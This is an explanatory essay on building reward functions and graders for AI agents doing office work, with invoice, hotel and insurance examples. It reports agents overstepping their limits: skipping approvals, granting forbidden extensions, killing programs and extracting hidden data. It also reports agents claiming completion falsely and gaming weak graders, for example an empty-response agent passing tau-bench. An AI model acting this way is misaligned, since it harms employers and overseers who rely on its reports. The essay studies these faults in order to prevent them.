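Noise, or variation unrelated to the agent's work, is a separate problem. Suppose a supplier offers a 2 percent discount for early payment, so an agent that enters the 12,400-dollar invoice promptly saves the firm 248 dollars. Suppose also that the firm's monthly profit varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars. A developer would need about 8 × (20,000 ÷ 248)², or 52,000, monthly profit figures with the discount and as many without it for the 248-dollar difference to equal two standard errors, a common minimum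 for telling an effect from chance.

In the meantime, GRPO trains the agent on the noise. If four equally good attempts happen to end with monthly profits of 101,000, 100,500, 99,500 and 99,000 dollars, their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, as large as if the agent's work had caused the differences. These errors cancel out only over a great many groups. Cursor also finds its live reward noisy and needs large batches to make progress, but it has many user reactions to learn from, since Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Few accounts departments will ever have that much data.

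For human workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a related result. When tasks do not affect one another, the best bonus rate on a task is

bonus rate = value of extra effort ÷ (1 + *r* × *k* × σ²)

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *k* is how fast the work becomes more burdensome and σ² is the variance of the noise. With *r* × *k* set to 1, the rate falls from the full value of the effort when there is no noise to half of it at a variance of 1 and a tenth at a variance of 9. The reason is that workers dislike pay that depends on luck. An AI agent needs no such compensation, and the developer bears the cost of noise in extra attempts.

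The economists also cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure, for instance because the firm sold in teams. The contribution of a software agent in an office is often similarly hard to measure. The profit on an order depends on the buyer, the warehouse and the price of copper as well as on whoever entered the invoice.

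A developer can avoid most of the noise by choosing a narrower figure, such as the total of early-payment discounts, which rises by 248 dollars whenever the agent earns one. But the firm cares less about that total than about its profit, and an agent could also raise the total by promptly paying a forged invoice.

### Consequences that nobody wrote down

Despite these problems, real figures can reflect harm that no list of requirements mentions. The forged invoice meets all eight requirements, yet the firm is 12,400 dollars poorer. Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument for live training. In a simulated environment, they argue, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted trick in effect becomes a bug report. Live training also removes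 the need to simulate users, which the team considers much harder than simulating a computer.

This argument is persuasive where the people affected can see the harm and react soon, as programmers who get broken code usually can. But the team's claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward captures what users want, and for a time Composer's did not. Cursor discovered that the agent was asking too many clarifying questions by monitoring how often it edited code. The problem didn't show up in the reward, because asking questions kept the reward from falling.

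Business metrics can also help developers find faults in a reward function. A developer can train an agent on checks written for each task and keep the metrics out of the reward, so that the agent isn't trained directly to improve them. If suppliers then start returning duplicate payments while the agent's scores stay high, the developer knows to look for a fault in the check for duplicates.

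## Defining success by the records left behind

A developer who keeps business metrics out of the reward has to write checks for each task, and those checks need something dependable to inspect. The main method is to test the final state and ignore what the agent says about its work. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox as grading the records rather than the agent's statements.

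Two benchmarks from 2024 judged agents by the records they left behind. Tau-bench scored a customer-service conversation by the state of the database at the end. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, accepted different routes to a goal but checked for unwanted changes elsewhere.

### Two hotel bookings

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. The task counts as done only if the preference appears on the booking and the support ticket is marked as solved with the right resolution.

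The 1,450-dollar suite case failed in the opposite way, because the room and the payments changed when they should have stayed the same. Kundu and Milletari recount that Qwen3.8-27B skipped the manager's approval, told the traveller the truth about the change, and marked the ticket solved.

In both cases the conversation reads like good service. To see how often failures look like successes, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85 percent of them, the agent ended with a closing message that asked nothing further. In 81 percent it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67 percent the last tool reply also contained no error. A reward based on those three signs would have rewarded two-thirds of these failures. The researchers deliberately chose weak signs, and a careful reader of the whole transcript would catch more failures. But that reader would need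 to know the company's policy and check every value against the records, which is most of the work of checking the final state.

### From a request to a set of checks

Li and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and four universities, define a task as five parts. In the quiet-room task they are:

- **A starting state:** a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
- **A goal:** the traveller wants a quiet room.
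- **Tools:** commands for reading and changing bookings, tickets and customer records.
- **A simulated user:** the traveller, who has the booking reference.
- **Hidden checks:** tests of the result that the agent cannot see.

Each check returns 1 or 0. It can look at the final state, at the changes since the start and, where necessary, at the agent's last message. With *m* checks, the reward is their product:

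reward = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

The agent receives nothing before the end, and a single zero makes the whole reward zero.

Scoring relies mostly on comparing the database the agent left with a copy the developers prepared to show how it should look at the end. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each database. If the fingerprints differ, the attempt fails, and the program lists the fields that don't match. The comparison catches missing changes, wrong values and extra changes. Among failed attempts, 78 percent had a wrong value somewhere, 43 percent had an extra change and 25 percent lacked a required change.

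In 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the score depends only on the records. In the other 30, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. In Microsoft's test for the quiet room, for example, the question is whether the agent said that the preference depends on availability, because no database field holds that. In the 477 tasks, an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this gap because a language model's opinion would add noise to the score.

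The checks don't require the agent to follow particular steps. Microsoft shows a test that demands four tool calls in a fixed order, and explains that it would fail an agent that sensibly read the ticket first or skipped an unnecessary lookup. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 224 tasks on business software, likewise defines success as whether the expected change in the records happened, and keeps that separate from how the agent made the change.

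The checks must also be hidden from the agent, which could otherwise read the expected database and copy it. The documentation for OpenEnv, a shared interface for training environments, lists the checks, the user's private facts and the login details among the things that stay inside the environment.

### The invoice as a condition

The eight requirements for the 12,400-dollar invoice already describe a final state. Written as checks, they need a ninth:

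| Check | What must be true when the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | One new invoice record has the right supplier, invoice number, invoice date, due date and amount |
| 6 | That record has the PDF as an attachment |
| 7 | No other record has the same supplier and invoice number |
| 8 | The record carries a manager's approval |
| 9 | Nothing else differs from the starting state, apart from a list of permitted changes |

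Without the ninth check, an agent could earn full reward even if it overwrote the supplier's bank details, deleted an old invoice or emailed the PDF to the wrong firm.

The list of permitted changes is necessary because saving the invoice also changes other records. The accounting software automatically adds 12,400 dollars to cleaning expenses and to the total the firm owes, writes a line in a log and moves on to the next record number. If the developer left these changes off the list, every correct attempt would fail. Free text needs an exception too. In one successful ThinkingBox run, GPT-5.4 summarized the quiet-room request on the ticket in several sentences of its own, so the comparison evidently doesn't require fixed wording there.

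Some firms would also need to check the order in which steps happened. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that nobody may post an invoice until the firm has approved the purchase order and verified the inventory. The final state can show that the approval and the verification exist, but not always that they came before the invoice.

All this is a lot of work for one invoice, and *EntWorld* reduces it by generating tasks from the structure of the databases behind six business programs. A language model writes both the request and the database query that will test the result. The system then runs each query to confirm that it works and undoes any change. This produced 1,756 tasks, but a query that runs correctly may still not test what the request means.

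### One fault, no reward

The product is a strict rule. An agent that does everything right except obtain the approval meets eight of the nine checks, so an average would give it 0.89, while the product gives it 0. For this invoice, the product is closer to what the employer wants, because eight correct details do not make up for an unauthorised payment. The same is true if the only error is naming the wrong supplier.

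Requiring an agent to pass every check also makes tasks much harder. If an agent passes each of nine checks 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes them all only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). To pass the task 90 percent of the time, it would have to pass each check 98.8 percent of the time. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated customer-support organisation, using criteria that experts had written for each task. When an attempt had to satisfy every criterion, the leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, solved fewer than 35 percent of the tasks.

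### Passing once and passing twenty times

A firm that enters hundreds of invoices cares more about whether an agent does the job every time than whether it can do it at all. Li and colleagues therefore ran every model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
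|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 reliably solves almost twice as many tasks. Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved only 68 of them every time.

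An agent that succeeds at a task 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of passing 20 times out of 20 (0.95²⁰). So the model may usually get a task right even if that task is missing from the last column.

The same calculation explains why two reliability figures for Qwen3.8-27B differ, though both come from the same attempts. The model passed 38 of the 507 tasks every time, or 7.5 percent, but Li and colleagues also report its reliability over 20 attempts as 10.93 percent. To get the higher figure, they took the share of attempts the model passed on each task, raised it to the 20th power and averaged the results. A task passed 19 times out of 20 therefore contributes 0.36 to the total before averaging, but adds nothing to a strict count. They chose this formula because it still separates models that rarely or never pass all 20 attempts, but it tends to overestimate reliability.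 For GPT-5.4, the strict count of 128 tasks is 25.25 percent, the figure in Microsoft's first post, and the formula gives 30.62 percent.

Inconsistent results are a nuisance for an employer, but GRPO needs them because it learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task. Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 415 of the 507 tasks, compared with only 129 for GPT-6 Astra, which would therefore have far less to learn from in similar tasks.

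### Training on the final state

For the training experiment, Microsoft used the product of the checks directly as the reward. Li and colleagues first had the untrained Qwen3.8-27B try a larger set of tasks. They dropped those it would probably pass less than 8 percent or more than 90 percent of the time, which left 187. Each training step used 18 tasks with eight attempts at each, so the 50 steps took at least 7,200 attempts.

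After training, the model passed 107 benchmark tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38, but its average pass rate rose only from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. The number of tasks it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. Training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, as one would expect from GRPO.

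The gains were uneven. In the bank's IT support, the average rose by almost 15 points. In retail, it rose by about four, which is less than the standard error of either figure. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, more than doubled its overall pass rate, from 5.7 to 13.3 percent, with most of the improvement in retail. At the bank and the consulting firm, it had almost never succeeded before training and still failed about 97 percent of the time afterward.

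It is also unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other kinds of work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog describes the benchmark as outside the training distribution, meaning that its tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. But the notes published with the code claim only that the tasks are new and come from the same kinds of workflow. The 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the benchmark to check.

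### What the request leaves out

A final-state check compares the records with one exact answer, but people rarely ask for things exactly. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) measured how this affects agents in a calendar program. When the request to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar contained the calendar's exact identifier, agents succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary words. Some agents took the first of Bob's calendars that seemed to match, and others invented an identifier. Turing doesn't say how many attempts these percentages are based on.

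The vaguer request made the task harder for the agent but not for the grader, because Bob still had one project calendar and the same database query could test both versions. An invoice request can also be vague without being harder to grade. If the firm has two suppliers called Brightway, the agent can use the tax number on the PDF to look up which one is right.

Grading is unreliable when the correct result depends on a fact that isn't in the records. Suppose an invoice is dated 3 March, arrives on 10 March and asks for payment within 30 days. The due date is 2 April if the firm counts from the invoice date and 9 April if it counts from arrival. If no policy document settles this, a check that accepts only 2 April tests whether the agent guesses the intended rule. The developer can add the rule to the policy or give the answer to a simulated user whom the agent can ask.

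ThinkingBox relies heavily on simulated users, which introduce errors. They are instructed to use only the facts they have and never to invent a name, date or number. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of their messages and flagged 6.3 percent for an unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of 60 flagged messages, so the true rate is probably lower. Still, an agent that acts on an order number invented by a simulated user will leave the wrong records through no fault of its own.

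Agents also differ in how well they ask questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) presents 285 long tasks and a method for removing information from the instructions. Leading models varied widely in how well they recovered when they could question a simulated user. They differed most in the quality of their questions, how often they asked unnecessarily and how often they misread the answer. A final-state reward does little to discourage unnecessary questions. ThinkingBox stops a conversation after ten follow-up messages from the user, but below that limit an extra question doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

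Sometimes a request doesn't mention the required change. In one ThinkingBox task, a shop's customer asks for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and correctly reported that it was open and urgent, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. The agent still failed because it didn't put the ticket on hold. The shop's policy requires a hold during the investigation when the carrier has marked a parcel as delivered but the customer hasn't received it. Failing the agent is fair if its job is to run the help desk according to policy, but nobody could have worked out this requirement from what the customer said.

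### Several acceptable endings

Even a complete request may have more than one good result. Turing's example check for Alice's calendar access counts the permission records that make her either a "writer" or an "owner" of the calendar, and passes if there is exactly one. This avoids failing an agent for choosing either role. But it also lets an agent pass after giving Alice more control than she may need, because an owner can usually decide who else gets access. And since the query covers only Alice's permissions, it would pass an agent that had also shared Bob's calendar with the whole company. A second check on everyone else's permissions would catch that mistake.

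Li and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using only tasks with a single correct final state. Reviewers revised or excluded any task in which the policy supported conflicting outcomes. This makes the scores trustworthy but limits how far they apply to office work in general. Developers were able to state an exact condition for success in 507 realistic tasks, but we can't infer what share of a help desk's or an accounts department's work would allow one, and the researchers say their tasks are not a representative sample.

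### When the right result is a refusal

In a car-insurance task, a customer whose $210 payment is a week overdue asks for an extension. The company allows customers in her category two extensions a year. One agent looked up her history, saw that she had already used both, and granted a third. No tool reported an error, and the customer got what she wanted, but the attempt failed because the correct final state contains no new extension.

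An agent that rightly refuses a request and an agent that does nothing can leave the same database, so a check on records may not tell them apart. ThinkingBox separates them by the records that a proper refusal should leave. In another insurance task, a customer wants a copy of her insurance card but can't supply her policy number or the answer to her security question. GPT-5.4 passed by declining to issue the card, opening a ticket that explained why and marking it as pending, whereas an agent that did nothing would have left no ticket.

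Greater reluctance to act cannot explain the trained model's improvement across the whole benchmark, because the benchmark's reviewers required every task to fail an agent that takes no action. It could explain the model's success with the hotel suite, though, since an agent that had only become more reluctant to act would also have left the booking alone.

The invoice's eighth check requires a manager's approval, which an honest agent cannot guarantee. If the manager refuses, the record should end up unapproved, with the refusal noted on it. If the manager is away, the record should be a draft with a request still pending. The developer has to decide in advance how the simulated manager will respond and write a separate condition for each response.

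## Rules about how the work is done

Suppose the agent must also pay the 12,400-dollar invoice, but only after the manager approves it. In one attempt, it enters the invoice, gets the manager's approval and pays. In another, it enters the invoice and pays before asking the manager, who then approves. Both attempts leave the same invoice record, marked as approved and paid. A reward computed from that record is 1 for both, so training on it does not discourage paying before approval.

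"Approval before payment" is a history-dependent requirement because it depends on the order of events as well as the result. Offices have many such rules. For example, a clerk should read a customer's record before changing it, and shouldn't open the payroll file while looking for an invoice. Reading a file usually changes nothing in the database, so even a perfect comparison of final states can't show whether the agent read too little or too much.

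Sometimes the records show the order. If the accounting software stores the times of the approval and the payment, an ordinary check can compare them. Software can also make the wrong order impossible. In one ThinkingBox task that Li and colleagues describe, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access. The access software can't add the new level while the old one is in place, so the agent has to revoke the old one first, and the final records are enough to show that it did.

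A developer can also have the simulated manager refuse some invoices. An agent that pays a refused invoice before asking fails, because the final state shows a payment without approval. An agent that asks first and leaves the invoice unpaid passes. The final-state reward therefore favours asking first, even though no check tests the order. This method does not help with the payroll file.

### What a Markov reward can express

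A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. The total for an attempt is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting slightly less. If the state is just the contents of the database, a final-state reward is a Markov reward that is zero until the last step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). In their main definition, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the same total on average and every other policy earns less. They proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

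For example, suppose a large invoice needs signatures from two different managers, and the firm's only managers are Anna and Ben. The agent chooses who signs first and who signs second. The state shows which signature is still missing, but not who gave the other one. A Markov reward can give *a*₁ points for choosing Anna first or *b*₁ for Ben, then *a*₂ for choosing Anna second or *b*₂ for Ben.

| First signature | Second signature | Total reward | Allowed? |
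|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben | *a*₁ + *b*₂ | Yes |
| Ben | Anna | *b*₁ + *a*₂ | Yes |
| Anna | Anna | *a*₁ + *a*₂ | No |
| Ben | Ben | *b*₁ + *b*₂ | No |

The two allowed totals add up to *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₂, and so do the two forbidden ones. If both allowed totals were higher than both forbidden totals, the sum of the allowed totals would be higher too, which is impossible. Giving the second reward less weight doesn't help, because it shrinks *a*₂ and *b*₂ by the same factor.

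A Markov reward can still train an agent to follow one of the allowed orders. If *a*₁ and *b*₂ are set to 1 and the others to 0, Anna followed by Ben earns 2. But Ben followed by Anna is just as acceptable and earns 0, which is less than the 1 earned by each forbidden pair.

The example adapts one by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in it. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express, and the share generally grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. We can't infer from environments this small how many office rules have the same problem.

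The result also depends on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that constructing the state in a simple way resolves the counterexample. If the state shows that Anna has already signed, a Markov reward can give a point for choosing Ben and none for choosing Anna again.

Another solution is to keep several totals instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some set of totals can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the example, one total could count Anna's signatures and the other Ben's. GRPO requires a single number, which could be the product of the two counts, since that is 1 for either allowed pair and 0 for either forbidden one.

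The theorem therefore doesn't prevent developers from rewarding an agent for following the rules. A grader that reads the whole transcript at the end of an attempt can see who signed first. This is harder to check for a grader that sees only the final database.

### Keeping a log

The most direct remedy is to include the history in the state. In Li and colleagues' formal description of ThinkingBox, the state has four parts: the business records, the simulated user's private information, a log of events relevant to grading, and whether the attempt is still running. The final checks can use anything in the log. A check for the invoice would search the log for the payment and then for an earlier approval of the same invoice.

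Logs cause a problem for learning methods that estimate the value of each state separately, because each history becomes its own state. With ten possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ histories. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying rewards that don't depend on history. The growth matters much less for GRPO, which needs only one score per attempt.

### A machine for "approve, then pay"

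Most rules require remembering only a few facts. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a compact way to remember them. A reward machine has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and at each step it produces a reward. The machine for "approve, then pay" needs two states and an end:

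```
           manager approves               agent pays
              reward 0                     reward 1
 WAITING ------------------> APPROVED ------------------> END
    |
    |  agent pays
    |  reward 0
    v
   END
```

Any other event leaves the machine where it is. In the attempt where the agent asked first, the approval moves the machine from "waiting" to "approved", and the payment then earns 1. In the attempt where the agent paid first, the payment ends the run with no reward, and the later approval doesn't change that. The same payment earns a different reward depending on what came before it, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only the database. It becomes Markov once the state also includes the machine's own state.

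In one example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, and the attempt ends without reward if the agent steps on a decoration. A rule against opening the payroll file would work the same way.

A real firm would need a few more arrows. If someone changes the amount after the approval, the machine should go back to "waiting". If the manager refuses, it should move to a state in which leaving the invoice unpaid earns the reward. Since the machine tests only the order of events, the developer would multiply its result by those of the checks on the invoice record. A grader can run the machine over the log after the attempt ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues also wanted to show the machine to the agent so that it could learn faster.

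*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express the pattern in the signature example, ranking AB and BA above AA and BB. But because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot count without limit. It can express the car insurer's maximum of two extensions a year, since it needs to distinguish only none, one and two. If the number of parcels has no upper limit, however, it cannot express a rule that refunds must never outnumber returned parcels.

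In an office, recognising the events may be the harder part. A reward machine relies on a program called a labelling function to report which events have just happened. In a grid world, this function only has to look up the agent's position. For the invoice, it has to determine whether an email saying "fine by me if the price is right" is an approval. If the manager must instead approve the invoice by clicking a button in the accounting software, the function only has to check for the click.

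### When a rule about order blocks a good route

A rule about the steps an agent takes can also penalise good work. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that a reward machine may require one event before another even when the reverse order would sometimes be more efficient. In CraftWorld, a simple environment based on Minecraft, an agent can build a rope bridge from wood and grass or an iron bridge from wood and iron. A machine based on the single plan "get wood, get grass, use the toolshed" makes no allowance for an agent that finds grass first or has iron close by.

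Their remedy starts from partial-order plans, which specify only the orderings that matter. Wood and grass must both come before the toolshed, but in either order. They compute all such plans for a goal and combine them into one machine. They proved that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, and in three CraftWorld tasks agents using the combined machine earned more.

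For the invoice, a permissive machine would let the agent match the purchase order before or after asking the manager, as long as it did both before paying. But the developer must first describe what every action requires and what it changes. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. The machine also forbids any route missing from the description, and an accounts department has many more unusual cases than CraftWorld.

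Li and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping any task whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, although their formal description allows such checks. The benchmark still tests for bypassed approvals, but only where the bypass leaves a wrong or missing record. Its confidentiality checks are similarly limited. In some hotel tasks, a language model checks whether the agent's final message to the customer reveals a confidential classification of the hotel, but this does not detect whether the agent looked up the classification without a good reason.

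Dropping those tasks makes sense for a benchmark that has to be fair to many different agents. An employer training an agent for its own accounts department would probably accept some loss of flexibility to prevent unauthorised payments. It shouldn't accept that loss for a rule such as "open the supplier list first", because an agent that finds the right supplier by another route has done no harm. A path rule is worth enforcing when breaking it is harmful even if the final records are right.

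### Side effects outside the written checks

Path rules and final-state checks both require the developer to know in advance what might go wrong. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) cannot cover every possible failure. After applying the rubric, their Universal Verifier, an AI judge for web tasks, therefore searches separately for unrequested actions that had a material effect and that the rubric has not already penalised, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart or buying a warranty along with the product.

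The verifier produces two scores. The first is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and an unrequested purchase almost always makes it a no. The second measures how well the agent carried out the work, and it falls only in proportion to how serious such a side effect is. A developer who trained on the second score alone might still reward an agent that does most things well but adds a small warranty the user didn't ask for.

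The search relies on screenshots and the history of the agent's actions, so it can miss anything that neither shows. If saving the invoice automatically sent an email to the wrong supplier, the screen might show only that the invoice had been saved. The judge also has to identify which changes the task required, which is difficult without access to the firm's policy.

*OSWORLD 2.0* takes the opposite approach in its safety reports, applying eight fixed checks to a subset of the tasks. The checks cover leaked credentials, damaged documents, an overfull disk, leftover background processes and several ways of loosening security settings, such as adding a user to a privileged group. In an audio-mixing task, for example, an agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files and ended up filling the disk.

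Fixed checks can find faults that never appear on screen, but only the kinds that someone thought of. The researchers found other questionable behaviour by separately analysing 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about 14 percent, the agent extracted hidden application data, for instance from the browser. In about a third, it bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcibly closing a program. One agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Some of this behaviour may be harmless, such as reading a value from a web page's code, but editing a program's internal data can skip the controls the program would have applied.

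The table shows how these methods differ on four possible faults in the invoice task. It assumes that the accounting database stores no times and that the only path rule is "approve, then pay".

| Fault | Comparison of final records | "Approve, then pay" machine | Universal Verifier's search | OSWorld 2.0's eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid first, got approval later | Misses it | Catches it | May miss it, because the payment was part of the task | Miss it |
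| Changed the supplier's bank details | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the screen or action history shows it | Miss it |
| Gave a user special privileges on the computer | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the screen or action history shows it | Catch it |
| Opened the payroll file and closed it again | Misses it | Misses it | May miss it, because nothing changed | Miss it |

To catch the last fault reliably, the developer has to log which files the agent opens and write a rule that names the payroll file. Blocking access to the file would protect it, but the agent would then get no practice at leaving a file alone when it could open it.

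## Checks that pass bad work or fail good work

A developer can write a check that scores work incorrectly. Suppose the check for the amount on the 12,400-dollar invoice searches the whole saved record for "12400". An agent that types 14,200 in the amount field still passes if it copies "12400" into the comments. This is a false pass, because the agent gets a reward for bad work. A false fail occurs when the agent gets no reward for good work. For example, a check may require the exact text "2026-04-02" as the due date, while the software stores the agent's correct entry as "2 April 2026".

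A check that passes bad work usually tests too little, while one that fails good work usually demands something the task does not require. Fixing one problem can cause the other. For example, a check that searches a whole record for the correct amount will pass even if the amount is in the wrong field. Replacing the search with an exact comparison of the amount field fixes this, but the new check may fail a correct entry because it contains a comma.

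Because code-based scores are repeatable, a mistake that the check overlooks goes unpunished every time.

### How training magnifies a false pass

Suppose an agent enters the invoice correctly in 1 percent of its attempts, and in another 3 percent puts the right amount in the comments and the wrong one in the amount field. The grader rewards both, so it rewards 40 of 1,000 attempts. It has judged 97 percent of the attempts correctly, but 30 of the 40 that training reinforces are wrong.

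About 48 percent of 16-attempt groups contain at least one rewarded attempt, but only 15 percent contain a proper one. When a group has a single rewarded attempt, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, whether or not it deserved the reward. If training made both habits more common in the same proportion, the developer would see the average reward rise from 4 percent to 100 percent, but the agent would enter the invoice properly only a quarter of the time.

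Random errors do less damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a noisy grader by how often it passes wrong attempts and how often it fails right ones. According to Abrich's summary in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), training in this simplified model still leads to the right behaviour as long as right attempts pass more often than wrong ones. The invoice grader easily meets that condition, since it passes every right attempt and only 30 of the 990 wrong ones. If those 30 passes were spread at random across all kinds of mistakes, each kind would be rewarded about 3 percent of the time, and training would favour correct work, which is always rewarded.

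But the 30 passes are systematic. An agent that leaves the amount in the comments passes every time, so training rewards this as much as the proper way. Abrich cites other research that found systematic errors like this can stall training or make it collapse. In one experiment, making half of the training graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

False fails mostly slow learning down. If a grader randomly fails half of all good attempts, an agent that succeeds 2 percent of the time appears to succeed 1 percent of the time, and the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a rewarded one falls from 28 to 15 percent, but training still reinforces only good work. A consistent false fail can be worse because it can teach the agent a mistake. If the developer miscalculated the due date and wrote 9 April into the check instead of 2 April, an agent that calculates correctly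 gets 0 and one that repeats the developer's mistake gets 1.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers, had coding models write 603 graders for office tasks. When the company gave each grader the reference answer, a finished document known to be right, all 603 awarded it full marks.

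The team then took 38 tasks from fields including finance, law and engineering. In each finished document, they changed the single most important number, an error that would make the document worthless to a client. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document:

- 25 graders missed the error completely and again awarded full marks.
- 13 graders noticed it in one of their checks, but that check counted for so little in the weighted average that the score dropped by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent.

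Scoring the reference answer is a weak test of a grader because it shows only that the grader accepts one good document. A grader that gave everything full marks would pass. *UI-Mate*'s requirement that the untouched starting state score 0 would catch that grader, but not one that only checks for a new invoice with a PDF attached. To find that fault, the developer has to test the grader on a document that is nearly right.

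Shi and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 38 tasks, and their employer sells better-tested graders. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. If 8 percent of the 603 graders could fail such a document, a random sample of 38 would include none of them only about 4 percent of the time. In training, the 25 graders that missed the error would give an agent no extra reward for getting the most important number right.

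### What an agent earned by doing nothing

People make similar mistakes when they write graders by hand. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. Under the checklist, a benchmark lacks outcome validity if a pass doesn't mean the agent completed the task. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or can't complete it even with that ability. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

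Tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that scores the final database, can pass an agent that does nothing. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of those tasks and scored 38 percent, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent. On the retail tasks, the same empty-response agent scored 6 percent.

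A few other tau-bench tasks checked whether the agent's reply contained a particular piece of text. An agent that printed the entire database passed those too, because its output included the required text.

If the impossible airline tasks were used as a training reward, they would reinforce giving up without reading the fare rules. ThinkingBox prevents this by requiring the records that a proper refusal creates. Shi and colleagues report a related weakness in checks on office documents: when graders only checked that a file existed, an agent could submit a blank template or the unedited original and still score over 80 percent.

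### Paying attention only to what the task asked for

A check can also verify everything the task requested and still miss what else the agent did. Abrich tested this with mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately introduce a fault into something correct to see whether their tests detect it. Abrich started with a known good attempt at a task in AppWorld or WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

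In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct attempt sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the grader still passed the attempt. The grader matched each request to an expected payment by the coworker's name, so the duplicate matched the same expected payment as the original.

Across 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates, repeating the last action changed the data in tasks from five templates. The graders caught the repetition in three of those templates but missed it in the other two, which covered six tasks. Adding one check per template to count the new records led the graders to reject all six duplicates and still pass the six correct attempts.

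WorkArena had a check for unrequested changes, but submitting the form erased the evidence. A script in the web page was supposed to note when the agent filled in a field it hadn't been asked to fill in, but the note was stored in the page, and submitting the form loaded a new one. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 attempts that had filled in an extra field. Running the grader after every entry helped, but it still passed all eight attempts in which the extra field was the last one filled and was either a text field or a link to another record. A repaired version that stored the note outside the page rejected all 12 attempts with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

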